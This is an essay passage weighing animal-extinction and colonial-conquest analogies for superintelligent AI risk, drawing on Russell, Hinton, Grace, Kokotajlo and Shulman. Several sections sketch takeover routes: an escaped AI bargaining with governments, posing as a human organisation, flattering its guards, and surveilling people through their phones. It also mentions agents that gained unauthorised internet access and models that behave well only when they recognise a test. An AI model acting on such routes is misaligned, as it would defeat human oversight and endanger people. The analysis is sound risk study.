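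That tolerance has limits. Farmers and hunters in several countries now want fewer wolves and deer, and protection is weaker in many poorer regions, where large animals are still declining. Worldwide, about 47% of mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are threatened with extinction.

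## Does the comparison with other species fit people and AI?

Mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s. Conservation work has since raised their number to around 1,000, according to Information Matters, but their survival still depends on what people decide. Several prominent AI researchers have warned that people could be in a similar position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

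### Gorillas, sparrows and chickens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage leading to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future people choose to allow them. The problem is whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once machines are much more intelligent than they are. Russell used the comparison again in December 2025, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO.

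Russell uses the comparison with gorillas to argue for building AI differently, not to conclude that people will lose. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he proposes machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to would suggest that it was doing something they didn't want.

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl. The owl could help them build nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home, but most of the others think finding an owl's egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it difficult to learn taming without an owl to practise on, and Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

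In a June 2025 interview on the same podcast, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't "the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken" (transcribed in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*). He also put the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20%, but called this a gut feeling. He said that people have never had to deal with anything smarter than themselves, so anyone who claims to know what will happen is talking nonsense (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

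The fates of these animals differ. Gorillas could become extinct because people want their forests. The sparrows might be eaten by something they raised. Chickens are in no danger of extinction, since more than twenty billion are alive at any time, but people decide almost everything about their lives. If an AI treated people as people treat chickens, humanity would survive, but the result would still be a disaster for people.

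### What an analogy can prove

The comparison could support the modest claim that a more capable species can displace others without wishing them harm, or the stronger claim that this usually happens. It could also support the causal claim that whatever gave humans their advantage over other animals would give AI an advantage over humans.

These claims need different evidence. One clear case is enough to show that something can happen. Showing that it usually happens requires counting cases that weren't chosen because they ended badly. A claim about causes requires an explanation of why humans prevailed and a reason to think the same explanation applies to AI.

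The animal record easily supports the modest claim that an AI would not have to hate people to harm them. The people who exterminated the moa and the fur traders who killed the last sea cows wanted food and did not act out of hatred. Many smaller species have disappeared because people cleared a forest without knowing what lived there.

The comparison with other species doesn't show that an AI's aims would conflict with people's. Hunters' aims conflicted with the moa's survival because they killed moa for food. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) introduces Russell's gorilla comparison only after listing three conditions for disaster: the AI is at least as smart as the smartest human in every field, it pursues a goal that almost everyone would oppose, and nobody can change its goal or shut it down. The gorilla comparison illustrates how bad things could be if all three conditions held,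 but it provides no evidence about whether they will hold.

### How often does the weaker species lose?

Whether the comparison fits depends on which species are counted. Large land animals fared very badly in Australia and much better in sub-Saharan Africa, while small animals, plants and sea creatures mostly survived everywhere.

Some critics of the comparison argue that extermination is rare among all the relations between species. Many species help each other. People keep bees for honey and pollination, and in Ethiopia gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves are there to hunt rodents. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most have nothing to do with each other. These critics think a superintelligence might take as little interest in people as most people take in plankton.

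Counting every species makes the odds of survival look better than they are, because most species don't need anything that people want. Plankton in the open ocean aren't harmed by people's indifference, but a beetle will die out if people clear the only forest it lives in for a farm. People need land, fresh water, energy and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An AI building power stations and data centres on a very large scale would need several of these too.

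A species protected by its usefulness can also lose that protection. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, when farms and cities relied on them, and only about 3 million by 1960. Nobody set out to get rid of horses, but tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply, so owners stopped breeding them. A critic can fairly object that greater ability doesn't by itself make destruction more likely, because it makes cooperating with a weaker species or avoiding it easier too. But greater ability also makes the weaker partner easier to replace. An AI that could build good robots might have little need for people, just as farmers with tractors had little need for horses.

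People don't fit neatly into any group in the animal record. They are large and breed slowly, like most of the species that died out. But there are more than eight billion of them spread over six continents, and they can eat almost anything, as rats can. They also learn from one another, as sperm whales seem to have done when they became harder to harpoon. Predictions based on the record could range from near-certain extinction to near-certain survival, depending on which of these features matters most, so the record can't be used to work out a probability.

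### Was intelligence the reason humans prevailed?

The usual explanation for human dominance is intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) considers the argument that people should be careful about building something smarter than themselves, for the same reason that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if they had the choice. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

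Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, makes a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), noting that elephants don't rule over gnats. She thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, built up over thousands of years, and from systems such as banks and the internet that help strangers work together.

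Shared learning fits the extinctions better than individual cleverness does. The hunters who wiped out the moa had simple weapons, but they could teach one another what worked.

Grace argues that an AI slightly smarter than any human could not overpower humanity by itself. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By her reasoning, anyone who expects one such AI to outdo a whole society's weapons programme is overestimating it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

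But a developer would have many machines. Chan and colleagues' figures imply a workforce equivalent to about twenty million researchers, or 200 times the staff of the Manhattan Project. Most of that staff built and ran factories, so the comparison exaggerates what a workforce that only thinks could do. Still, a workforce of this size makes Grace's example much less reassuring. She acknowledges that the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals, and that the basic argument doesn't address this.

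Copying also helps AI share knowledge, the advantage Grace thinks mattered most for humans. Hinton said he became worried when he realised how much better digital minds are at sharing what they know. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at extracting information from what humanity already knows and at coordinating, so AI may be "in an even better position" than the usual argument suggests once the explanation of human success is corrected.

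Her strongest remaining objection is about what she calls affordances, the opportunities a society gives its members. Bob can use modern technology because he has rights, wages and a bank account. AI systems have none of these unless people provide them, and the income from their work goes to their owners. Grace also points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world.

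The Mensa example illustrates the effect of law more than the effect of intelligence. A clever person can't take a neighbour's house, because millions of people support the courts and police that would stop them. Gorillas had no such protection from humans. The dispute is over whether people could enforce their rules against AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already obtained internet access that nobody had given them.

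Grace also tests the pessimistic argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, do things no individual could and often seek power, yet people don't expect them to end humanity. She suggests some differences that might explain this, including that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. That difference is very important because a company that planned to kill everyone would need its employees to help, while a company staffed by AI systems might not need help from people.

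### Gorillas did not design humans

Carlsmith's main objection to the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. The Taipei Times (2024) makes the same contrast in its account of the gorilla problem, attributing the human lineage to pure chance. Yann LeCun, Hinton's former colleague, takes the objection furthest. According to Hinton, LeCun thinks people will always be in control because they are building the machines and will make them obedient.

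The reply is that developers choose the data, tests and rewards but don't write the AI's aims. Many different inner aims could produce good performance in training. Natural selection shows how far the resulting aims can differ from what was selected for. It favoured people who left more surviving children, yet people went on to invent contraception. Carlsmith finds such comparisons with evolution "somewhat sobering", and says that whether people's control over AI will be good enough is a further question.

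Dog breeding is probably a closer parallel to AI training than human evolution is. Breeders choose which animals reproduce without knowing how a dog's brain works, and most dogs turn out friendly. Some still bite, and several breeds have inherited diseases that breeders did not intend. But AI developers may have much less time to correct their mistakes than breeders, who had thousands of years. Recent models can also increasingly recognise a test, so they might behave well because they know they are being judged, which dogs at a show do not do.

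Design therefore gives people an advantage over the gorillas' ancestors, who had no choice about whether or how humans evolved. That advantage depends on developers' ability to find out what they have made. Bostrom's sparrows are a closer comparison than Russell's gorillas, because the sparrows could have stayed at home or learned to tame owls first. But an owl inherits a predator's instincts, whereas an AI starts without instincts and acquires its aims in training, so the fable makes the project look more dangerous from the start than it has to be.

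### Foresight and language

Most animals learned that humans were dangerous only by meeting them, if they learned it at all. Moa, for example, could not warn each other that people were sailing towards New Zealand. People, by contrast, can discuss a superintelligence decades before it exists, test weaker systems and agree on rules. They can also study the extinctions that human expansion caused.

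These abilities give people an opportunity to prepare, but they don't guarantee that anybody will use it. The sparrows could talk too, and they still decided to fetch the egg. Foresight is also less useful when nobody knows what to look for. Hinton contrasted AI with the atomic bomb, which had one obvious use and one obvious danger. He thinks AI has so many uses, including in weapons, that countries won't stop developing it.

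Language would let people negotiate with an AI, but it would also expose them to manipulation. People could bargain with an AI, which gorillas can't do with loggers, and a deal might suit both sides. Hunters could never persuade one herd of mammoths to betray another, but an AI that speaks every human language could make offers to rival governments, flatter the people guarding it or spread false reports about what it was doing.

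### An AI needs people to keep it running

Large animals supplied hunters with food, but the hunters had other things to eat. Current AI systems depend on people for their chips, buildings and electricity. No prey species ever controlled its hunters' food supply, so this dependence seems to be one of the biggest differences between the two cases.

This protection would end once an AI had capable robots, because it would then be like hunters who don't depend on a single prey species for food. People might also struggle to use their control over the power supply if hospitals, banks and food distribution relied on the same machines, because a threat to switch everything off is not very credible when it would hurt the people making it.

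The protection also assumes that the AI plans for its own survival. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a possible AI that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. It could rapidly deploy an organism that killed everyone, by accident or on somebody's instructions, even if it couldn't keep itself running for more than a year afterwards. Its dependence on people wouldn't protect them in that case, although it would limit the number of AIs with a good reason to attack.

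### A step that can't be repeated

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding rejects the comparison with apes more fundamentally. He argues that humans have two abilities that chimpanzees lack. Humans use symbolic language, which lets them build up complex knowledge such as physics, and they improve on the technology of earlier generations. Vinding calls each of these a step from zero to one, and thinks no later step can be as large. For example, a better theory of planetary motion would only slightly improve predictions that are already accurate, a far smaller change than developing physics in the first place.

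Vinding argues that these steps depended on culture as well as bigger brains. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but no surrounding culture that could teach it. He therefore doubts that a better "brain" in one machine would suddenly produce a comparable leap. He also thinks people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand humans. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans already have general sciences of mind. He also quotes Ramez Naam, who says he could use mathematics to describe the limits of a computer the size of the solar system.

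This is a good argument that a superintelligence wouldn't be completely incomprehensible, but a much weaker one that people could resist it. A general can know the top speed of an enemy's aircraft without knowing where they will attack. Some human societies conquered others when they were unequal, even though all of them had language and cumulative technology, so a rival doesn't have to be a new kind of being to win.

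AI may also involve a step from zero to one, the ability to copy a trained mind. No human society had this ability until recently, and a society that has it can turn one skilled worker into a million identical ones overnight. Vinding's list of past steps doesn't exclude new ones.

Vinding supports his case with chess, where the range of human ability is wide. A beginner is rated around 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, while Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would be rated about 3600. The human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, and by the end they had a million times more computing power.

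The ceiling of 3600 looks doubtful, since the program Stockfish already has a rating of 3700, although ratings from different groups of players aren't strictly comparable. More importantly, Vinding notes that a gap of 700 points leaves the weaker player with an expected score of only about 1.5%. So the gap between the best human and the best possible player is small by his measure, but the human would still lose almost every game. The wide human range suggests that an AI might take a while to climb from ordinary ability to the top, which makes it better evidence about warning time than about the outcome of a contest, which depends on the difference between the two sides.

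Vinding adds that these arguments don't justify complacency. He worries that people who imagine a single machine quickly surpassing everyone will neglect slower changes in culture and institutions.

### Ants that try to control humans

Even people who can see an AI coming may fail to imagine what it could do. Conitzer illustrates this with a story, told through humans' memoirs, in which ants have made humans serve them. He doesn't explain how the ants did it, because he only wants to know whether they would be pleased with the result.

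In one memoir, the ants have made humans enjoy killing anteaters. The humans build enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies for the satisfaction of spearing them, and the anteaters eat some of the ants. The ants didn't forbid this because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer suggests that people might similarly never understand what had harmed them.

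Stricter rules avoid the farms but create other problems. In another memoir, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. When a fungus spreads, the humans know how to develop a treatment but aren't allowed to, and many colonies collapse. Limiting humans to giving advice works no better, because nobody can explain infectious disease to an ant. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, but its members dispute the decision, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer.

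People are better placed than the ants in one respect, because they have the relevant concept. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and some residents began breeding rats to collect it. Anyone who knows that story can see how a reward for dead anteaters might go wrong. But the officials also had the concepts they needed, and they didn't foresee the rat farms. So a plan can fail because of something its makers didn't foresee, even if it is easy to understand afterwards.

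Conitzer accepts that the comparison with ants may be too extreme. A superintelligence might understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of studying it, and people could then still take a useful part in decisions. He doubts this, and mentions quantum physics as a sign that human understanding has limits, since it remains unintuitive after a century of work. But physicists still use quantum theory successfully to make predictions and build things.

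The rules that fail in the memoirs fail in different ways. Anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. The rule that forbids the fungus treatment only deprives them of help they wouldn't have had without humans. Conitzer allows that people might settle for an AI that missed many opportunities. For someone who mainly wants to survive, a restrictive rule that wastes most of a superintelligence's abilities could be a success, provided it held.

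### Mothers and babies

Hinton has since proposed a more hopeful comparison. According to BetaKit, he told a conference in Toronto that people should think of AIs as mothers and themselves as babies. A baby gets its much more intelligent mother to feed it, comfort it and stay awake at night because she cares about it. Hinton wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares more about people than about itself. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", and put the risk of human extinction, "optimistically", at less than 15%.

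A more capable being can be devoted to a less capable one, as mothers are to their children, and a more capable species can endanger another without meaning to, as humans have endangered gorillas. These examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more likely with AI.

For the comparison to hold, developers would first have to know how to create such an instinct. Babies never had to create it in their mothers, because natural selection did so over many millions of years. Parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants. The only comparable pressure towards AIs that care about people comes from the choices developers and customers make, and those choices may reward an AI for seeming to care.

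An AI would also have to care about the right thing. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, because a cuckoo chick's large open beak triggers the same feeding response as their own chicks' beaks. An AI might likewise learn to care about something that usually accompanies human wellbeing, such as expressions of satisfaction, and then pursue that in ways that harm people. Animal mothers also generally limit their care to their own young, so a lioness devoted to her cubs will still feed them another animal's calf.

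The caring instinct would have to survive as the AI changed or helped to build its successors. Supporters can reasonably answer that an AI that really cared would try to preserve the instinct, just as a loving mother wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving her child. But this helps only if the first version has the right instinct. There would also have to be enough caring AIs, and they would have to be strong enough, to deal with any hostile ones, because Hinton expects them to be people's only protection against rogue AIs.

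Even if all of this worked, people would give up a great deal of control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it can't decide where the family lives. Real babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas one of Hinton's slides described humans as having "full but rather limited potential". His proposal might save people from going extinct as some of the gorillas' relatives did, but it would not preserve the supremacy and autonomy that Russell asked about.

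### Where the comparison stops

The history of other species gives people a reason to worry about an AI that is far ahead of them and competes for the same resources. It shows that a rival can be dangerous without hatred, and that a species can lose everything when its rival changes faster than it can adapt. This is enough to reject the assumption that things will turn out well by default, but it doesn't show that preparation will fail, because no animal in the record prepared.

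Whether an AI's aims would conflict with people's depends on its training, and the evidence has to come from studying AI systems. How far ahead it would be depends on how quickly its abilities grow and how much it can do without human workers. Comparisons with animals also can't show how much language, planning and political organisation would help the weaker side. The closest evidence on that comes from encounters between human societies with very different technology, since both sides could talk, plan and form alliances.

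## What happened when unequal human societies met?

Unlike moa and mammoths, the Aztecs were able to gather reports on the Spaniards from the moment they landed, send them gifts and envoys, and argue about whether to fight. Some writers on AI therefore prefer to compare a superintelligence with human conquerors and colonisers.

The two sides differed in equipment, organisation, resistance to disease and experience, but they had the same kind of brain. An AI's advantages could be much larger, so the fact that some societies held out is only limited evidence that people could hold out against an AI.

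Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin criticised, gave the best-known version of the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought an AI starting in one laboratory would need almost godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. He replied that small groups of Europeans had seized huge territories with real but modest advantages.

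### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés first fought Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs, and then allied with it. In November he entered the island capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

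The arrangement collapsed in 1520. The governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the force and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city rebelled. The Spaniards fought their way out on the night of 30 June with heavy losses. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés besieged the city in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. The city fell on 13 August, about 28 months after the landing.

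Francisco Pizarro brought 168 soldiers to Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, in November 1532. An epidemic had recently killed the Inca emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. On 16 November he came to meet the Spaniards in the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men attacked from the surrounding buildings, killed a large share of the attendants and captured Atahualpa.

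Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon, but the Spaniards needed another forty years to finish the conquest. Atahualpa's subjects paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him in 1533 and entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, that November. They installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he rebelled in 1536. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

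Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. His attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and rival merchants kept using the Red Sea route. Kokotajlo therefore goes too far when he says Afonso had carried out his plan to control the ocean's trade by that year.

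### Weapons, disease, allies and experience

Kokotajlo wrote his essay from Wikipedia articles and then checked it against a long nineteenth-century history of both American conquests. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he published predictions with a confidence level for each before reading the history, then reported how accurate they were. He had expected steel armour to matter most, but afterwards ranked horses first and armour second, with guns below steel weapons. In Mexico, the fleet of small warships the Spaniards built on the lake may have been necessary for victory.

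Better weapons let a small force survive battles it should have lost, but they did not make it invincible. Kokotajlo writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs nearly wiped out the expedition several times. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home.

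Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Epidemics killed rulers as well as soldiers, left survivors too weak to farm, and started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Over the following century, repeated epidemics may have killed 90% or more of the population in parts of the Americas. In tropical Africa, by contrast, malaria killed large numbers of Europeans, and they conquered little of the interior until quinine protected them in the nineteenth century.

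Kokotajlo first accepted the criticism and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three histories. His argument is partly arithmetical. If a conqueror is outnumbered 10,000 to one and disease kills 90% of his opponents, he is still outnumbered 1,000 to one. But a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people, including its commanders, is much weaker than a healthy society one-tenth the size, because the survivors may be ill, hungry and leaderless.

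The timing of the epidemics is better evidence of disease's role than the arithmetic. Cortés controlled the Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain his early success. It may well explain why he won after the rebellion, although the epidemic also killed his Tlaxcalan allies. Kokotajlo thinks Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%, so even by his estimate the critics could well be right. In Peru, the epidemic arrived before Pizarro and probably caused the civil war, so nobody can tell how he would have done against a united empire.

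Historians also credit much of the Spanish conquest to the Spaniards' allies. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, emphasises that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the war as a civil war in which Spaniards played a secondary part. He lists epidemic disease and native disunity among five causes of the outcome, according to a SuperSummary study guide. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complains that earlier historians had already debunked much of what he attacks, which suggests that his emphasis on allies was not eccentric.

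Kokotajlo can accept this, because he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror wins a battle, attracts allies, and uses them in the next one, so he doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. People join him partly because they expect others to, which makes him what game theorists call a Schelling point, an obvious choice for people who want to coordinate. Even on the lower estimate of native warriors at the siege, Spaniards were little more than 1% of the attacking army.

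The Tlaxcalans had good reason to help Cortés, because doing so got rid of a dangerous neighbour, the Aztecs. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes native leaders pursuing their own political aims throughout. After the war, the Spanish treated Tlaxcala better than its neighbours, but it still came under their rule. The alliance had helped to create a power that no local state could control.

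The invaders also knew more about this kind of encounter. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* notes that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his expedition, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro through their mountain defences, Atahualpa walked into an ambush, and his generals kept obeying him after his capture. A warning from Mexico might have prevented all three mistakes, even with the same weapons. Kokotajlo speculates that if the Aztecs had spent twenty years secretly watching the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean, they would probably have defeated Cortés and much larger invasions later.

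### Settlers in Australia

Britain took Australia, where no empire ruled the several hundred Aboriginal peoples. In January 1788, eleven ships brought a little over a thousand people to Sydney, most of them convicts and their guards. Estimates of the Aboriginal population at that time range from about 300,000 to more than a million. In 1789, smallpox killed perhaps half of the Aboriginal people living around Sydney.

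The colony was weak at first and nearly ran out of food in 1790. Pemulwuy, a Bidjigal man, led attacks on it for about twelve years. But the people living near the colony had no reason to expect millions of settlers, and most Aboriginal people lived too far away to have heard of it. Over the following decades, farmers moved inland with sheep and cattle and took the water and hunting grounds, and settlers and police killed many of those who resisted. Massacres continued into the 1920s. By 1901 there were about 3.8 million settlers and roughly 100,000 Aboriginal people.

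A weaker society can have more than a century to respond and still lose its land. Many Aboriginal peoples had their best chance to stop the colony before they had seen a colonist. A slow loss of control to AI could happen the same way if each step looked small and local, and the people who first saw the danger were too few to act on it.

The newcomers' aims also affected the outcome. In *Human vs AI colonizers*, part of *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Patel points out that human conquerors usually have a reason to preserve the population, because much of a territory's value lies in its people. The Spaniards needed people to work the mines and pay tribute. British settlers in Australia mainly wanted land and brought most of their own labour, although some cattle stations later relied on Aboriginal workers. An AI with capable robots would need local labour even less.

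Shulman answers that the incentive to exterminate depends on how many rivals there are. A lion that fights one neighbour to the death may only help its other rivals, and AIs that failed to cooperate might avoid ruinous wars for the same reason. But he expects the threat of mutual destruction to deter AIs less than people, because an AI may not mind losing most of its copies as long as some survive with the equipment to rebuild industry. With present technology that equipment would be very large, so this danger depends on future inventions.

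### An AI that recruits human allies

Shulman used Kokotajlo's example of the conquistadors to argue that people might carry out much of an AI takeover. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could offer advanced technology to a country that was behind in the AI race, in return for computers and factories. If one government refused, the AI could approach another, and each might fear that a rival would accept. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to accept, but acknowledged that the AI could also pretend to be a human organisation.

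The AI would need fewer allies if it made each one stronger. Shulman says American forces in the Iraq wars inflicted about a hundred casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were accurate. AI could improve targeting and the interpretation of sensor data much further. These improvements depend more on better software than on new factories, so they could come early.

Patel raised Vietnam and Afghanistan, where poorer societies with old weapons outlasted the United States. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but law, ethics and reputation limited what they could do to the population. He thinks an AI in control of a territory could suppress a rebellion by watching everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones. People who threw their phones away would find it harder to organise. American soldiers could also go home when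 the war no longer seemed worth fighting. A superintelligence might have nowhere else to go, and so might stay, as settlers did in Australia.

### Japan, Siam and Ethiopia

Some societies kept their independence against much stronger powers. The table gives three of the best-known cases. The starting dates are debatable, since each government knew something about the danger earlier.

| Society | Start | Outcome | Years | Losses |
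|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1853, arrival of an American squadron | 1905, victory over Russia | 52 | Decades of unequal treaties |
| Siam (now Thailand) | 1855, unequal treaty with Britain | Late 1930s, last treaty restrictions removed | About 80 | Claims in Laos, Cambodia and Malaya |
| Ethiopia | 1868, defeat by a British expedition | 1896, victory over Italy | 28 | The Eritrean coast, and occupation from 1936 to 1941 |

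Japan had been closed to the West since the early seventeenth century, apart from a small Dutch trading post near Nagasaki, according to Macmillan's *Introduction to Thinking Through Sources 19*. An 1825 order, quoted in a Macmillan chapter on the opening of Japan, told officials to drive foreign ships away "without second thought". Japanese officials learned from the Dutch that Britain had defeated China in 1842. The Dutch king warned them in 1844 that Japan could be next, and in 1852 Dutch traders told them an American expedition was coming. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, Japan still had no adequate defense against steamships and modern guns.

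Japan's government gave way to gain time. On 31 March 1854 it signed a treaty that opened diplomatic relations with the United States. Later treaties gave foreigners low tariffs and their own courts. Western ships bombarded two Japanese domains in 1863 and 1864, and leaders there who had wanted to expel the foreigners began buying Western weapons instead. Men from the same domains helped overthrow the government in 1868. The new government conscripted an army, built schools and railways, hired foreign engineers and sent many of its own leaders abroad to study. In 1905 Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima with battleships built in Britain.

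China could buy from the same suppliers as Japan. It owned two German-built battleships, more heavily armoured than anything in the Japanese navy, when Japan defeated it in 1894–95. The Chinese fleet was short of suitable shells, and China's other regional fleets gave it little help. Small Wars Journal's *Easy Victories, Hard Defeats* (2025) asks why Japan rose while China stumbled, and looks for an answer in the connection between war and society. The naval war suggests that access to a rival's technology helps a state much less if the state can't organise its use.

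Siam relied more on diplomacy. It accepted an unequal treaty with Britain, reformed its administration and gave up outlying territory to save the centre. Its rulers also made skilful use of a rivalry between Britain and France that they hadn't created. Britain held Burma to the west and France held Indochina to the east, and both preferred a weak state between them to a shared border. In 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of Siam's central river valley.

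Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, played the European powers against each other and bought modern rifles and artillery from them, including some from Italy. He renounced an 1889 treaty with Italy that made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate in the Italian text but not in the Amharic one. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, his army of roughly 100,000 defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas. Like the sperm whales that learned to avoid sailing boats, the Ethiopians had a defence that worked until the attackers changed their technology.

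### Which cases get counted

Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a third conqueror like them, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. He argues that luck or individual genius is unlikely to explain three such men from one small region in one generation. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that they were flukes, but a search for successful conquerors can't show how often such attempts fail.

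In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve failed expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 expedition to Florida fits this description, since only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland are known to have survived. Other failures were military defeats. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to use horses and pikes against the Spaniards, drove them out of most of their territory around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s.

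A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* adds that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states. The last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Division helped Cortés find allies, but it also meant that no captured ruler could order all the Maya to obey. The Aztec and Inca empires had concentrated power in one place, where an invader could seize it.

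Cases of successful resistance have the same selection problem as successful conquests like Cortés's. Anyone who studied only Japan would overestimate the chances of catching up. Burma, Egypt and Vietnam also had established governments when they faced European power, and all three lost their independence. The Zulu destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in January 1879 but lost the war by July. In 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent states in Africa.

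The length of a conquest also depends on which event marks its end. Kokotajlo's critic argued that the Spaniards took centuries to control most of the people they claimed to have conquered. Kokotajlo replied that the relevant point is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences come much later. Warning time ends at the same point. That point can be hard to identify, because most colonies in Asia and Africa eventually regained independence. They were able to partly because their populations had survived and the colonial powers had become less able or willing to hold them.

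### Which advantages would people have against an AI?

Distance helped the societies that held out. Perry's squadron was months from home, and Italy had to ship an army to the Red Sea. But an AI would run on computers inside the societies it threatened, connected to the same networks. People do have working states, and they start with far more control over the AI's surroundings than Japan had over Perry's, though it is less certain that their governments could act together.

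Time is harder to count on. Suppose a society starts G years behind its rivals, absorbs c years' worth of their technology each year, and faces rivals who advance by s years' worth. It catches up after

G / (c − s) years.

With the illustrative values G = 50, c = 2 and s = 1, catching up takes 50 years, close to Japan's 52. If an intelligence explosion made the rivals advance ten times as fast, the same society would fall another eight years behind every year. To catch up, it would have to learn more than ten times as fast as its rivals used to invent.

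People might be able to play rival AIs off against each other, as Siam did with Britain and France. But a developer's systems could be copies of one model, which would have less reason to compete. Even real rivals can agree at a third party's expense. European powers were bitter rivals in the 1880s, but they still negotiated rules for claiming African territory without consulting the people who lived there. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* says the comparison assumes, among other things, that AIs compete with each other and that some expect to grow weaker relative to others. An AI that expected a stronger successor might act before it was ready. This could give people a warning, or it could mean an attack before they had prepared their defences.

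Knowing about earlier conquests would not give people the advantage it gave Pizarro, because an AI trained on human writing can know about them too, and nobody has met a superintelligence before. People's best source of experience is weaker AI, and the Aztecs and Incas had nothing similar to practise on. Developers and outside testers can watch weaker AI cheat, break rules or try to escape, and prepare for more capable versions.

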